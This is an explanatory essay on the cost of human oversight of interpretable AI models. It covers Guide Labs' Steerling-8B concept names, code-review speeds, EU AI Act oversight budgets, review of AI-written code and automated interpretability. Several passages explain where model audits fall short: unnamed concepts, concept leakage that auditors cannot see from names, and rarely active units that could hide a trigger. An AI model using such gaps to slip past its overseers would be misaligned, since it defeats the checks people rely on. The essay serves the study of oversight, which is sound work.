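Guide Labs checked the concept names against the text mostly by machine. Mistral's model scored 12.2 million pairs of a concept and a chunk of text from 1 to 5, and people rated the concepts in 50 chunks. At ten seconds per pair, one person would have needed about 34,000 hours, or 18 working years, to score them all. The average machine score was 3.50, and 98% of pairs scored at least 2, the threshold for success. That threshold is low, since the instructions define 2 as "weakly present", with only a minimal connection or a surface-level mention.

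On the samples that both rated, people gave scores about 0.4 points higher than the machine, so the machine's scores were not inflated. But the machine had written both the names it was scoring and the tags they were based on. A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless group of words and then approve it. Guide Labs recognised this danger and ran a separate study with people to check whether it had happened.

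### What nine annotators made of the names

The study began with 100 concepts, ten from each of the nine largest subject areas and ten from the rest. For each concept, Guide Labs drew up a list of words that were unusually common in the chunks carrying its label:

*lift of a word = its frequency in chunks with the concept ÷ its frequency in all chunks*

A word that makes up 0.1% of ordinary text and 2% of text about a concept has a lift of 20. Nine annotators saw only these word lists, without the machine's names for them. They named each list themselves and rated how clearly its words formed a recognisable concept.

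The annotators judged the concept recognisable in 55% of their 303 responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent or noisy in 17%. The poor ratings mean that someone checking the library would often hesitate, but they do not prove that the concepts are bad, since the word list may have been a poor summary or the annotator may not have known the subject. The annotators all agreed on whether the words formed a coherent concept in only 53% of cases.

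Eight annotators then rated how well competing names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts. They did not know where the names came from, and nobody rated a name they had written.

| Source of the name | Average fit out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Mistral's model | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |
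| A deliberately vague filler | 1.62 |

The names from Mistral's model did better than the annotators' names, and both clearly beat the wrong ones. This is good evidence that the model was not just producing plausible names for noise. It is weaker evidence that machines name concepts better than people do, because the model was given the underlying tags and the annotators had only the word lists. The 34 concepts are also only about one in a thousand of those in the library, and Guide Labs accepts that the study does not certify each name.

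Wrong names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.30, so some must have received a 4 or a 5. A single reader doing a full check would therefore accept some wrong names, which is a reason to have several readers check each name.

The study tested the names against the text and did not involve Steerling. To test the model, Guide Labs looked at the tokens that each concept favours most. For example, a concept for academic and commercial publishing favours "ISBN", "Publisher" and "Penguin". Mistral's model rated how well such tokens matched the names of a random sample of concepts, and the ratings averaged 3.77 out of 5. A 3 means that a significant share of the tokens are off topic, and a 4 means that there is only minor noise.

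### About 1,690 hours for every name

Suppose that three people check each of the 33,732 names independently, and that each takes one minute to read the name, the description and a list of typical words and decide whether they match:

*33,732 names × 1 minute × 3 readers = 101,196 minutes, or about 1,690 hours*

That is 211 eight-hour days for one person, or about a month for a team of ten. A company that can afford to train a language model can afford this, and so could a regulator or a university department. The list stays the same from one model to the next, so it needs checking only once, but the match between each concept's name and the tokens the concept makes more likely needs checking again for each new model.

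The one-minute figure is a guess, since Guide Labs did not report how long its annotators took. It seems reasonable for "Mindfulness and relaxation", but the list has more than 3,700 concepts in mathematics alone, and a reader without the right degree might be unable to judge some of those even after an hour. A real check would need specialists in many subjects. At three minutes per name, it would take about 5,060 hours, which a small department could still manage.

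### Concepts without names

The 101,196 unknown concepts have no names to check, so readers would first have to work out what each one means. At one minute per concept, three readers would need another 5,060 hours in total. If each reader took five minutes instead, the total would be about 25,300 hours, or 13 working years.

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) shows that many of the unknown concepts have a recognisable meaning. The method is to list the tokens that a concept favours and look for a theme. One concept stands for British spelling, another for "you" in six languages, and another for broken text encoding. On a coherence score calculated from the model's own numbers, the unknown concepts were lower, mostly between 0.20 and 0.30 compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the known ones. But a language model that labelled the concepts from their top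 tokens rated both groups about equally crisp, at 7 to 8 out of 10.

An overseer can't dismiss the unknown concepts as minor. In the finished model, each output score draws on at most 32 known concepts and 128 unknown ones, so up to four fifths of the concepts behind a word may have no name on the list. Harmful behaviour that the list's designers did not foresee would be more likely to appear among the unknown concepts, or in the residual, than under a name they had chosen.

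### When a name leaves something out

A concept's name can be correct but incomplete, because the concept's activation can also carry information the name doesn't cover. This is called concept leakage. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept named "sports" that also encodes gender. Suppose its activation were 0.90 in passages about men's sport and 0.95 in passages about women's. A reader would see "sports" in both cases and agree with the name, but the rest of the calculation could use the difference, and the contributions would still add up exactly.

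Leakage arises because training rewards better predictions. If a slightly higher activation helps the model guess the next word, training tends to push it up, regardless of the concept's name. To limit this, Guide Labs replaced the model's own activations with the correct labels for part of the training, so that training could not adjust them. It phased this out during the last 150 billion tokens, because nobody can supply correct labels when the model is in use.

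An auditor could not detect leakage by reading a concept's name or the list of tokens it favours, because both stay the same whether the activation is 0.90 or 0.95. The auditor would have to test whether gender can be predicted from the "sports" activation, then repeat the test for every other concept and every other kind of hidden information that might matter. Checking 33,732 concepts for ten sensitive attributes would take 337,320 tests. A computer could run them, but people would have to choose the attributes and interpret the results.

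The publishing concept shows a milder form of the same problem. It raises the scores of "ISBN" and "Penguin", but it also lowers the scores of "problem" and the programming term "breakpoints", which a reader would not expect from its name. Guide Labs discovered this when it tried to suppress the concept by simple subtraction and the unrelated words became more likely. It then changed the method so that suppression only affects words whose scores the concept raises.

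*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) raises a broader doubt about giving one name to one direction in a model's hidden state. Hewitt found a single direction that steers ordinary language models towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. Adding together two directions that each produced one task could also produce an unrelated third task. Steerling's final step avoids this problem because it is a plain sum. But when Guide Labs steers the model, it also adds a concept's direction at earlier layers, which are not plain sums. The concept's name may therefore describe what the direction does in the final step better than what it does at those earlier layers.

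### The network behind the concepts

The concept layer makes up about 4% of Steerling's weights. Nearly all the rest belong to an ordinary 32-layer transformer that processes the text and produces the hidden state. A reader can see that the concept "Risk and Danger" is active but not how the network activated it. Guide Labs says it does "not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". Steerling is inherently interpretable only in its last step, and understanding the other steps takes an overseer the same work as it would for any dense model.

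Some kinds of local reading require only the last step. A version of Steerling trained to follow instructions was asked "Should I put all my savings into one stock?" It replied that this was not an easy choice and recommended diversifying. The five concepts that contributed most to one passage of the reply were "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets", "Retail Speculative Trading", "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address". A person can read those names in a few seconds.

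The five concepts tell the reader what the passage is about, which is already fairly clear from the passage. Bad advice to put everything into one stock might well have drawn on the same five. Guide Labs says the concepts on its list are mostly topics, and a topic can't show whether a statement is true or whether the model had a good reason for making it.

Reading every contribution to every output isn't feasible. A 300-token reply can involve up to 48,000 contributions, which would take more than 13 hours to read at one second each. Guide Labs shortens the work by adding up the contributions over a whole passage and ranking them. But a reader who looks only at the top five is assuming that the rest can be ignored, as is a doctor who looks only at the six largest terms in a pneumonia model.

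Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) uses the concepts in a more promising way. Its audit starts from a harmful output, such as instructions for making explosives, identifies the concepts that drove it, and traces the output to related training documents. The operator can then suppress those concepts without retraining the model. This could save investigators a lot of time, but somebody has to notice the harmful output first.

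### Do these models get easier to understand as they grow?

Guide Labs concludes that they do, on the measures it used. The company trained a series of small models, fitted curves to their results and used the curves to forecast how Steerling would perform.

| Measure | What it tests | Forecast | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Whether the model detects the concepts labelled in a text | 0.002 | 0.002 |
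| Independence loss (lower is better) | Whether known and unknown concepts carry separate information | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | How much of a prediction comes from concepts instead of the residual | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Known concept alignment (higher is better) | Whether the tokens a concept favours match its name, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.77 |

Among the small models, all four measures improved with more computing. The forecasts for Steerling were fairly close, although two were slightly too optimistic. This was a demanding test of the curves because Steerling used about 250 times as much computing as the largest small model.

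Training directly rewarded the first two results in the table and pushed towards the third, so it is unsurprising that more computing improved them, just as it improves text prediction. The match between tokens and names is more informative because nothing in the main training rewarded it directly. A short later phase of training pushed concepts towards suitable tokens, but the small models did not go through that phase and still improved.

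Steerling did not improve steadily as it trained. The match between concepts and their names peaked at nearly 4 in the first third of training, then fell to 3.73. The separation between known and unknown concepts got much worse in the final third, which Guide Labs blames on its training schedule. Later training partly reversed the decline. Scale seems to help when the rest of the training recipe is right, but Guide Labs did not discover that its recipe was wrong until it trained at full size.

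An earlier report, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), compared three sizes of model and found that larger ones separated their concepts better but detected them no more accurately. It used a different measure of detection, so its result and the later one can both be correct, but the improvement in detection depends on the measure used.

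Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), published in August, separates two things that "scale" usually lumps together. The computing needed for training is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a fixed budget can pay for a larger model or for more text. Guide Labs fitted each measure to both:

*measure = limit ± (A ÷ weightsᵃ + B ÷ tokensᵇ)*

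The limit is the value the measure approaches as model size and the amount of text both grow, and the exponents *a* and *b* show how quickly each one helps. The formula explained 62% to 94% of the variation between models, compared with 49% to 75% for computing alone. Larger models mainly got better at detecting concepts and keeping them separate, while more text mainly improved the match between concepts and their names. That match probably matters more to someone checking names, so a company that spent its whole budget on a larger model could end up with concepts that are more distinct but have less accurate names.

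In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found that scaling up vision models did not make them more interpretable. Those models were not trained with a fixed list of named concepts, so the finding does not contradict Guide Labs' result. It does suggest that any improvement in interpretability comes from the training method rather than from size.

None of the four measures records how long a person takes to understand anything. Cleaner separation and better names should make each concept quicker to check, but nobody has timed readers on a small and a large version of the same model. The amount to read stayed constant only because Guide Labs used the same 33,732 names at every model size. With the names fixed, a more capable model's extra knowledge has to go into the unknown concepts, the residual or new combinations of existing concepts.

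Guide Labs hopes to expand the list into the millions. If three readers each spent a minute on every name, checking one million names would take them a combined 50,000 hours, or 26 working years. To keep the total at 1,690 hours, the concepts in larger models would have to be clear enough for a reader to check each one in two seconds.

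## What does human review cost, and what happens as systems multiply?

A person reviewing code at the recommended speed reads about 200 lines an hour and finds a little over half of the defects. Software is the best-measured comparison for a readable model, because a program is also a procedure that people can read line by line, and researchers have timed code reviewers for decades. An organisation can manage one careful reading of a few thousand lines, but the total reading time becomes large when it has hundreds of systems, retrains them several times a year, or has people review every decision.

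### Two hundred lines an hour

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. The programmers used the Personal Software Process, a method in which they log their time and mistakes and review their own work before testing it. Review speed affected the share of defects they found, even after the analysis adjusted for differences in ability. At 200 lines an hour or slower, reviewers found more than half of the defects in code and nearly two thirds of those in designs. In later data from courses in the same method, reported in *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), reviewers found 62% of the defects in code and 53% of those in designs.

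Faster readers seem to miss more. In a study of 2,500 industry reviews, summarised by the software developer Mike Conley, reviewers who went faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. But people may also go faster through code that has fewer defects, which weakens this evidence. According to an article on industrial reviews in CMCrossroads, the number of defects found per line drops sharply once a review covers more than 200 lines. The article recommends reviewing at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, so 5,000 lines would take at least 13 sittings.

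People do not always keep to the recommended speed. Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, found that programmers may review their work consistently but too quickly to be effective. Years of experience made no significant difference to software quality. An organisation therefore can't assume that senior staff will read well at any speed, and has to give them enough time to review.

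At 200 lines an hour, each line takes 18 seconds. The table compares this with times for other kinds of reading and for one mathematical proof.

| Activity | Time per piece |
|---|---|
| Following one more line of a small rule set | about 1 second |
| Reviewing one line of code at 200 lines an hour | 18 seconds |
| Judging one rule (the labour equation's invented value) | 2 minutes |
| Understanding one connection in OpenAI's string-closing circuit | about 53 minutes |
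| Proving one line of the seL4 kernel correct | about 2.8 hours |

One rule in a model may hold as much as several lines of code. A reviewer working at the recommended speed can read six or seven lines in two minutes, so the invented value of two minutes per rule looks reasonable for a rule with a few conditions.

Code is probably easier to review than a learned model of the same length. Somebody wrote each line for a reason, usually gave its parts meaningful names, and can answer questions about it. A code reviewer also mostly looks for places where the program doesn't do what its author intended. The asthma term in the pneumonia model accurately reflected the training data, and a reader had to know about intensive care to see the danger.

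### What it costs to be certain

seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls everything else on the computer. Its developers wanted to know that it contained no mistakes at all, so they proved mathematically that the code does what its specification requires. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built it, the proof covers 7,500 lines of code. It runs to 200,000 lines, or roughly 3,500 printed pages. People wrote it by hand and a computer checked it.

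Designing, documenting, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, which includes new research and new tools. Lin (2026), in notes on the original paper, gives about 11 person-years for the proof specific to seL4. At 1,920 working hours a year:

*11 years × 1,920 hours ÷ 7,500 lines = about 2.8 hours per line*

One person could review the same 7,500 lines in 37.5 hours, so the proof took about 560 times as long as a single careful reading. But the proof covers every possible input, whereas a careful reader typically misses more than a third of the defects. The proof still assumes, among other things, that the hardware works properly.

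Reaching this certainty about a medical model would also require a specification to prove the model against. Kernel developers can state precisely what the kernel should do when a program asks for memory, but nobody can say precisely which pneumonia patients will die, which is why the model is learned from data. A proof could establish narrower facts, for example that the predicted risk never falls as blood pressure becomes more dangerous, but human readers would still have to make most of the judgements about whether the model makes medical sense.

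### When machines write the code

AI systems now write a large share of new software, and human review has become the constraint. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, calls review the next bottleneck. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that practitioners worry about a growing imbalance between the effort of producing a change and reviewing it. Overseers of readable models would face the same imbalance, because a computer can train a new model much faster than a person can read one.

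Each machine-written change also seems to take slightly more review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. If the number of changes doubled and each took 11.8% more work, the total work would rise by about 124%, mostly because of the doubling.

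Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A pull request is a proposed change that others can discuss before the project accepts it. About 61% of these pull requests had no recorded review, and going by the published counts, 16% had a human reviewer.

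Some projects review very little code, whoever wrote it, so those figures may exaggerate how neglected AI-written code is by comparison. Duma and colleagues also compared changes by agents and by people within the same projects. The first three rows below are based on their counts.

| In the same projects | Changes by AI agents | Changes by people |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
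| Reviewed only by AI | 41% | 35% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 30% | 31% |
| Human comments that were not commands to an AI agent or other software | 66% | 94% |

People took part in reviews about equally often whether a person or an AI agent wrote the change, but what they did differed. About a quarter of the human comments on the agents' changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix an error. The rest include short remarks like "thanks", so counting them all as evaluation would overstate how much took place.

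Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging trend in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. Among agent-written changes that projects accepted, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the level for human-written changes. But for 40.1% of the agents' changes, the only person to examine them was the developer who had asked for them. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

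Other results conflict too. Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agent-written changes, while *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four out of five agents drew more comments than human-written changes. Both found that projects accepted agent-written changes faster. Yu and colleagues, whom Agarwal and colleagues cite, found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. None of these records shows how many lines an hour the reviewers read, so a project can report a human review for every change even if nobody read the changes carefully.

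Reviewers can avoid some of the work by choosing what to read. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) used simple features of 33,707 agent-written changes, such as their size and file types, to predict which would need the most work from reviewers. Projects had accepted 28.3% of the changes instantly. If reviewers had time for only a fifth of the changes, the method would pick out 69% of the high-effort ones. But it predicts only effort, and a dangerous change can be short. An overseer who used a similar filter on a readable model would still need another way to find a small, harmful rule.

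Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that AI writes most of the production code in the company's own AI research, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Steering can mean giving an instruction without reading the result, so the figure measures how much the work depends on people, not how much of it they check. It is also only a share, so if the number of changes grew tenfold and the share stayed at 88%, people would have to take part in ten times as many. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies track whether their oversight keeps pace with such automation.

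### What regulators expect review to cost

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated the cost of the rules for an average high-risk system, one worth about €170,000. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and policing.

| Cost for one high-risk system | Commission's estimate | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | €6,000 to €7,000 | Supplier |
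| Verifying that the system meets them | €3,000 to €7,500 | Supplier |
| Time spent on human oversight | €5,000 to €8,000 a year | Organisation using the system |

At an assumed €50 an hour, the oversight budget pays for 100 to 160 hours a year. In that time, one person could read 20,000 to 32,000 lines at the speed recommended for code, or spend two minutes on each of 3,000 to 4,800 decisions. A busy system could make more decisions than that within days.

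The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, put its total cost much higher, at €10.9 billion a year for European businesses by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. It took an estimate that compliance would add 17% to costs and applied it to all spending on AI. CEPS (2021), the research institute that produced the 17% estimate, called the result grossly exaggerated. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that critics had missed the key point that the requirements apply only to high-risk systems.

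The two sides also disagreed about whether to count quality management systems, the procedures a company follows to control how it builds its products. The think tank's figure includes them, and ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that one costs hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Commission staff left them out because most companies that make AI systems already have one. The dispute matters most to a small firm without one, whose costs the think tank put at up to €400,000, according to the website State of AI. Nearly all of that would be a fixed cost, which a company with fifty systems could spread across them, but it would still need reading time for each model.

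All these estimates predate the final law and today's language models. The main high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in 2025 the European Commission warned that late appointments of national authorities and missing technical standards could significantly raise costs. The duties for systems in areas such as hiring and policing now start in December 2027. Suppliers can assess some systems themselves, while others need an outside assessor. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 explain which systems need one, but they are not binding, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

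The Act does not require anyone to read a model's computation in full, and neither does New York City's Local Law 144, the best-known audit law in the United States. It requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit, no more than a year old, for automated tools that help decide whom to hire or promote. The auditor compares the tool's selection rates or scores across sexes and ethnic groups. This takes the same work whether the model has ten rules or ten billion weights, but it would not reveal a rule that harms a group defined by other traits. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their tools, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken it.

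Banks come closer to the kind of reading that inherently interpretable models allow. In 2011, American bank regulators issued guidance calling for people who had not built a model to examine its logic, assumptions and results, and for banks to review each model at least once a year. Large banks employ whole departments to do this, which shows that expert review can be a permanent job, at least where a regulator insists on it and each model can affect a lot of money.

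### How many systems, and how often do they change?

The US federal government's 2024 inventory of its AI uses listed more than 1,700 when it was first released that December, over twice as many as the year before. Agencies had classed 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety. Each entry describes a use, not a model, so two entries may share a model, and one entry may involve several. The count is still a reasonable starting point for estimating how many systems a large public body has to oversee.

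The number of versions varies much more. A hospital might keep a risk model for years, while a company that detects payment fraud may retrain its model every week because criminals change their methods. With the same model size and number of readers, retraining weekly would require 52 times as much reading as retraining annually, unless readers could reuse earlier work.

How much of an earlier review readers can reuse depends on how the new version differs from the old one. If the builders edit only one rule, a program can list the change, but the reader may also have to check rules that have not changed. For example, the builders might narrow the first rule in the Broward County arrest list from men aged 18 to 20 to men aged 18 and 19. The third rule, on people with more than three prior offences, would keep its wording but would now also decide the outcome for men of 20, whom the first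 rule used to cover.

Editing one graph in the pneumonia model leaves the other graphs unchanged, but retraining the whole model may change any of them. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. There are 142,506 ways to choose five of 30 possible inputs for a weighted sum, and Breiman noted that many of the resulting models may have nearly the same error. Removing a random 2% or 3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same accuracy.

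One version of a pneumonia model might rely on a patient's age, and the next on whether the patient came from a nursing home, because the two facts often go together. If both versions were right equally often, a test of accuracy would not reveal the switch. But they would make different predictions for a healthy 85-year-old living at home or a frail 60-year-old from a nursing home, so a reader who had approved the first version would have to review the second as well.

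The Rashomon effect also has an advantage. Rudin argues that if many models are about equally accurate, a readable one is likely to be among them. Builders can also save reading time by choosing, from the models that fit the new data well, the one closest to the version people have already read, though this might sacrifice a little accuracy. They could also keep the old model until a new one performs clearly better, which takes no work to implement and eliminates some readings entirely.

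Some parts, such as Steerling-8B's list of concept names, are designed to carry over from one model to the next. Sheng and Fu found little overlap between two versions of one network, so interpretations of circuits may not carry over.

A unit can need a new judgement even when it has not changed. If hospitals stopped sending asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, the asthma graph, already dangerous to act on, would also become wrong about the risk, and comparing the old and new versions of the model would not reveal the error. The EU's AI Act bases its rules for updates mainly on changes to the system. A supplier needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but not for changes it planned in advance and the first assessment covered.

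### Reading the model once or reviewing every decision

If two people each read a model of 5,000 rules at 18 seconds per rule, they spend a combined 50 hours. In the same time, they could review 750 decisions if each spent two minutes on every decision. For more than 750 decisions, reading the model takes less time, as long as nobody retrains it in the meantime.

The two kinds of review catch different problems. A reader of the complete model could find the asthma term before it affected anyone. A doctor reviewing one patient could notice that somebody had typed an age of 8 instead of 80, which no reading of the model would reveal. A high-risk system may therefore need both, and an organisation that chooses only one should know which errors it may miss.

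Article 14 of the AI Act requires someone to oversee each high-risk system. Victoria McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody specifies who. At many companies, McClune writes, the job goes to someone they already had, including senior staff who lost their jobs to AI and returned as contractors to supervise it. The article also mentions a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI were fired for letting AI do the grading. This is an opinion piece and the cases are anecdotes, but they fit the arithmetic of reading time. A reviewer with too many cases has to skim and is easily tempted by software that appears to do the checking.

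In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and argued against relying on such reviewers. He wrote that the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies ask, since they often defer to an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. He also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because having a human reviewer creates a false sense of security and shifts the blame for errors onto that person.

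Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both. For a readable model, a trial with planted faults could supply that evidence, and it would cost far less than a year of reviews that catch nothing. But Green's evidence mostly concerns people who review individual decisions, so it is weaker evidence against relying on experts who read a model once, without a queue of cases.

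### A worked example

An office that oversees the 227 federal uses affecting rights or safety can serve to put these figures together. Suppose that each use has one readable model with 5,000 rules, that agencies retrain it four times a year, and that two people read every version at 18 seconds per rule. The labour equation gives:

*227 systems × 4 versions × 5,000 rules × 18 seconds × 2 readers = 45,400 hours a year*

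That is full-time work for about 24 people. If each reader independently finds half of the faults, the pair finds 75%. The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which replaces reading the models with reviewing their decisions.

| Assumption | Hours a year | Full-time readers |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 45,400 | 24 |
| Readers check only a tenth of each version after the first | 14,755 | 8 |
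| Agencies retrain every month | 136,200 | 71 |
| Each rule takes two minutes | 302,667 | 158 |
| The office covers 1,700 uses | 340,000 | 177 |
| Two people spend two minutes each on 5,000 decisions per system | 75,667 | 39 |

A national government could afford any of these offices, even the one with 177 readers. The more doubtful assumption is that 5,000 readable rules could replace each system. Many of the government's uses of AI now involve language models, and nobody has such a list of rules for those models. The office would also need people who understand medicine, benefits, policing and the other fields the 227 systems cover, and a reader who knows one field can't simply review systems in another.

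The supply of outside reviewers is small by comparison. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The company compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

Six people together work about 11,520 hours a year, a quarter of what the imaginary office needs. With three readers per name, they could check all the concept names in Steerling-8B in about seven weeks. At the pace of OpenAI's researchers, they would read 12,960 connections of a weight-sparse transformer in a year, or about 0.13% of a model with ten million connections. METR's staff have much to examine at Anthropic besides the inside of a model, and Anthropic releases several models a year.

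## Can AI systems do the reading?

A language model can describe one small part of another model for a fraction of a cent. Getting descriptions that stay accurate on new text is now a bigger obstacle to reading models by machine than price. Machine-written descriptions did so reliably for only about 15% of the connections tested in one weight-sparse transformer and about 10% in another.

### How an automated interpreter works

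An automated interpreter is an AI system that describes the parts of another model and scores its own descriptions. It works from examples, in three steps:

1. A program runs the model on a large amount of text and records the passages in which a unit is active or makes a difference.
2. A language model reads some of those passages and writes a short description of what they have in common.
3. A language model uses the description to predict where the unit will be active in other passages. The better the predictions, the higher the score.

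In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. To score a description, GPT-4 used it to estimate how active the neuron would be at each token of a passage, and the researchers measured how closely the estimates tracked the neuron's real activity. Cammarata, who started the project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls in an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that the project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

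Many researchers thought neurons were hard to label because they often seem to respond to several unrelated things. They turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activity as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Features are often easier to label than neurons, but one model can have millions of them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline for labelling them at that scale. For each feature, a language model read 40 passages of 32 tokens with the active tokens highlighted. One feature was active in "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and the language model described it as words for movement or change, often a return. The researchers estimated that describing a million features would cost $200.

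They also reduced the computation needed for scoring. The language model only has to decide whether a passage activates the feature at all, rather than estimate the activity at every token. A second test marks particular words in a passage, and the model decides whether those are the active ones. A description that names the right words but not the right contexts can pass the second test and do worse on the first, so running both helps catch it.

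A language model that sees only the passages where a feature is most active tends to write a precise description that fits those passages but misses the weaker cases. If it sees passages from the whole range of activity, its description may be too vague to be useful.

Some units are active so rarely that the interpreter has few or no examples to work from. In one set of 131,000 features, an average of 15% in each layer were never active in ten million tokens of text. That fell to 1% with text closer to the autoencoder's training data. Inactive features are a concern for an overseer looking for a hidden trigger, because a unit that responds only to a rare combination of words would look much the same.

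Other units make sense only in terms of what the model writes next. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern. Cammarata similarly describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool analyzed only the preceding words. Often the neuron was detecting that "boat" came next. To handle such cases, Paulo and colleagues added a test that changes a feature's activity and checks whether the description fits the text the model then produces.

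### What a machine description costs

*Semantic Regexes* (2025) compares three ways of describing features and estimates that each costs about $200 per million features with GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, which is close to the earlier figure. With the larger GPT-4o, the estimate is about $3,000 per million.

Those prices are for a single attempt. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents an agent that revises its description of a feature four times. Before each revision, it writes new test cases, measures the feature's activity on them and collects criticism from a language model. This takes 13 calls to a language model and about 17,000 tokens per feature. It costs 34 times as much as one attempt, but still only $0.006 with GPT-4o-mini. At published prices, the same work would cost less than $0.13 with the most capable models.

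The table compares these prices with the human reading times for named concepts and for connections, assuming a person's time costs $50 an hour.

| Work | Cost per unit | Cost for 100,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| One machine attempt, small model | $0.0002 | $20 |
| One machine attempt, GPT-4o | $0.003 | $300 |
| Agent with four revisions, small model | $0.006 | $600 |
| Agent with four revisions, most capable models | under $0.13 | under $13,000 |
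| One person checking a concept name for one minute | $0.83 | $83,000 |
| Three people working out an unnamed concept, five minutes each | $12.50 | $1.25 million |
| One researcher understanding a connection in 53 minutes | $44 | $4.4 million |

The rows give costs for different kinds of work. OpenAI's researchers tested how each connection contributed to a behaviour, while a single machine attempt produces one unscored sentence. Even so, a machine could make thousands of attempts for what one minute of a person's time costs.

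Describing Steerling-8B's 101,196 unnamed concepts is an obvious use for such a tool, and the last column of the table gives the approximate cost of doing so for all of them.

### Describing one connection at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied an automated interpreter to two models built to be readable, OpenAI's weight-sparse model of Python code and Drori's sparse model of simple stories, and to two dense models for comparison. They tried to describe when individual nonzero weights matter.

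For each weight, they ran the model twice on the same text, once normally and once with the weight set to zero, and compared the predictions at every position. They collected the positions that accounted for 90% of the total difference, with eight tokens of context on either side. A language model, usually Gemini 3 Flash, then wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. Each rule is a short piece of Python code that is true at some positions in a text and false at others. For one weight in the OpenAI model, the rule is true whenever the current token is "import" or "from".

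Because the rules are code, a computer can test them without using a language model to judge them, whereas Guide Labs used one to score Steerling's concept names. The test switches the weight on at some positions and off at the rest, then measures the model's prediction error.

| Where the weight is on | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Everywhere, as normal | 2.340 |
| Nowhere | 2.350 |
| Only where the rule is true | 2.341 |
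| Only where the rule is false | 2.348 |

Switching the weight off everywhere adds 0.010 to the error. Recovery is the share of that damage that disappears when the weight is on only where the rule is true:

*recovery = 1 − (2.341 − 2.340) ÷ 0.010 = 0.9*

Inverse is the share that disappears when the weight is on only where the rule is false:

*inverse = 1 − (2.348 − 2.340) ÷ 0.010 = 0.2*

A good rule has high recovery and low inverse, because the weight should matter where the rule is true and hardly anywhere else. The score is the smaller of recovery (here 0.9) and 1 − inverse (here 0.8). Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count a weight as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75, so this one passes with 0.8. The "import" rule had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

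A rule that is true everywhere explains nothing, yet the formula gives it a perfect score, with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. The researchers therefore reject any rule that is true at more than half of the positions. A rule that is true at a random half of the positions would score about 0.5, well short of the pass mark.

### How many connections have a description that works

With 100 attempts per weight, some rules will fit the sample text by luck. To find out how many, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim chose the best rule on one slice of text and tested it on slices the language model had not seen. The last column of the table gives the robust rate, the share of weights whose average score on ten unseen slices was reliably above the pass mark.

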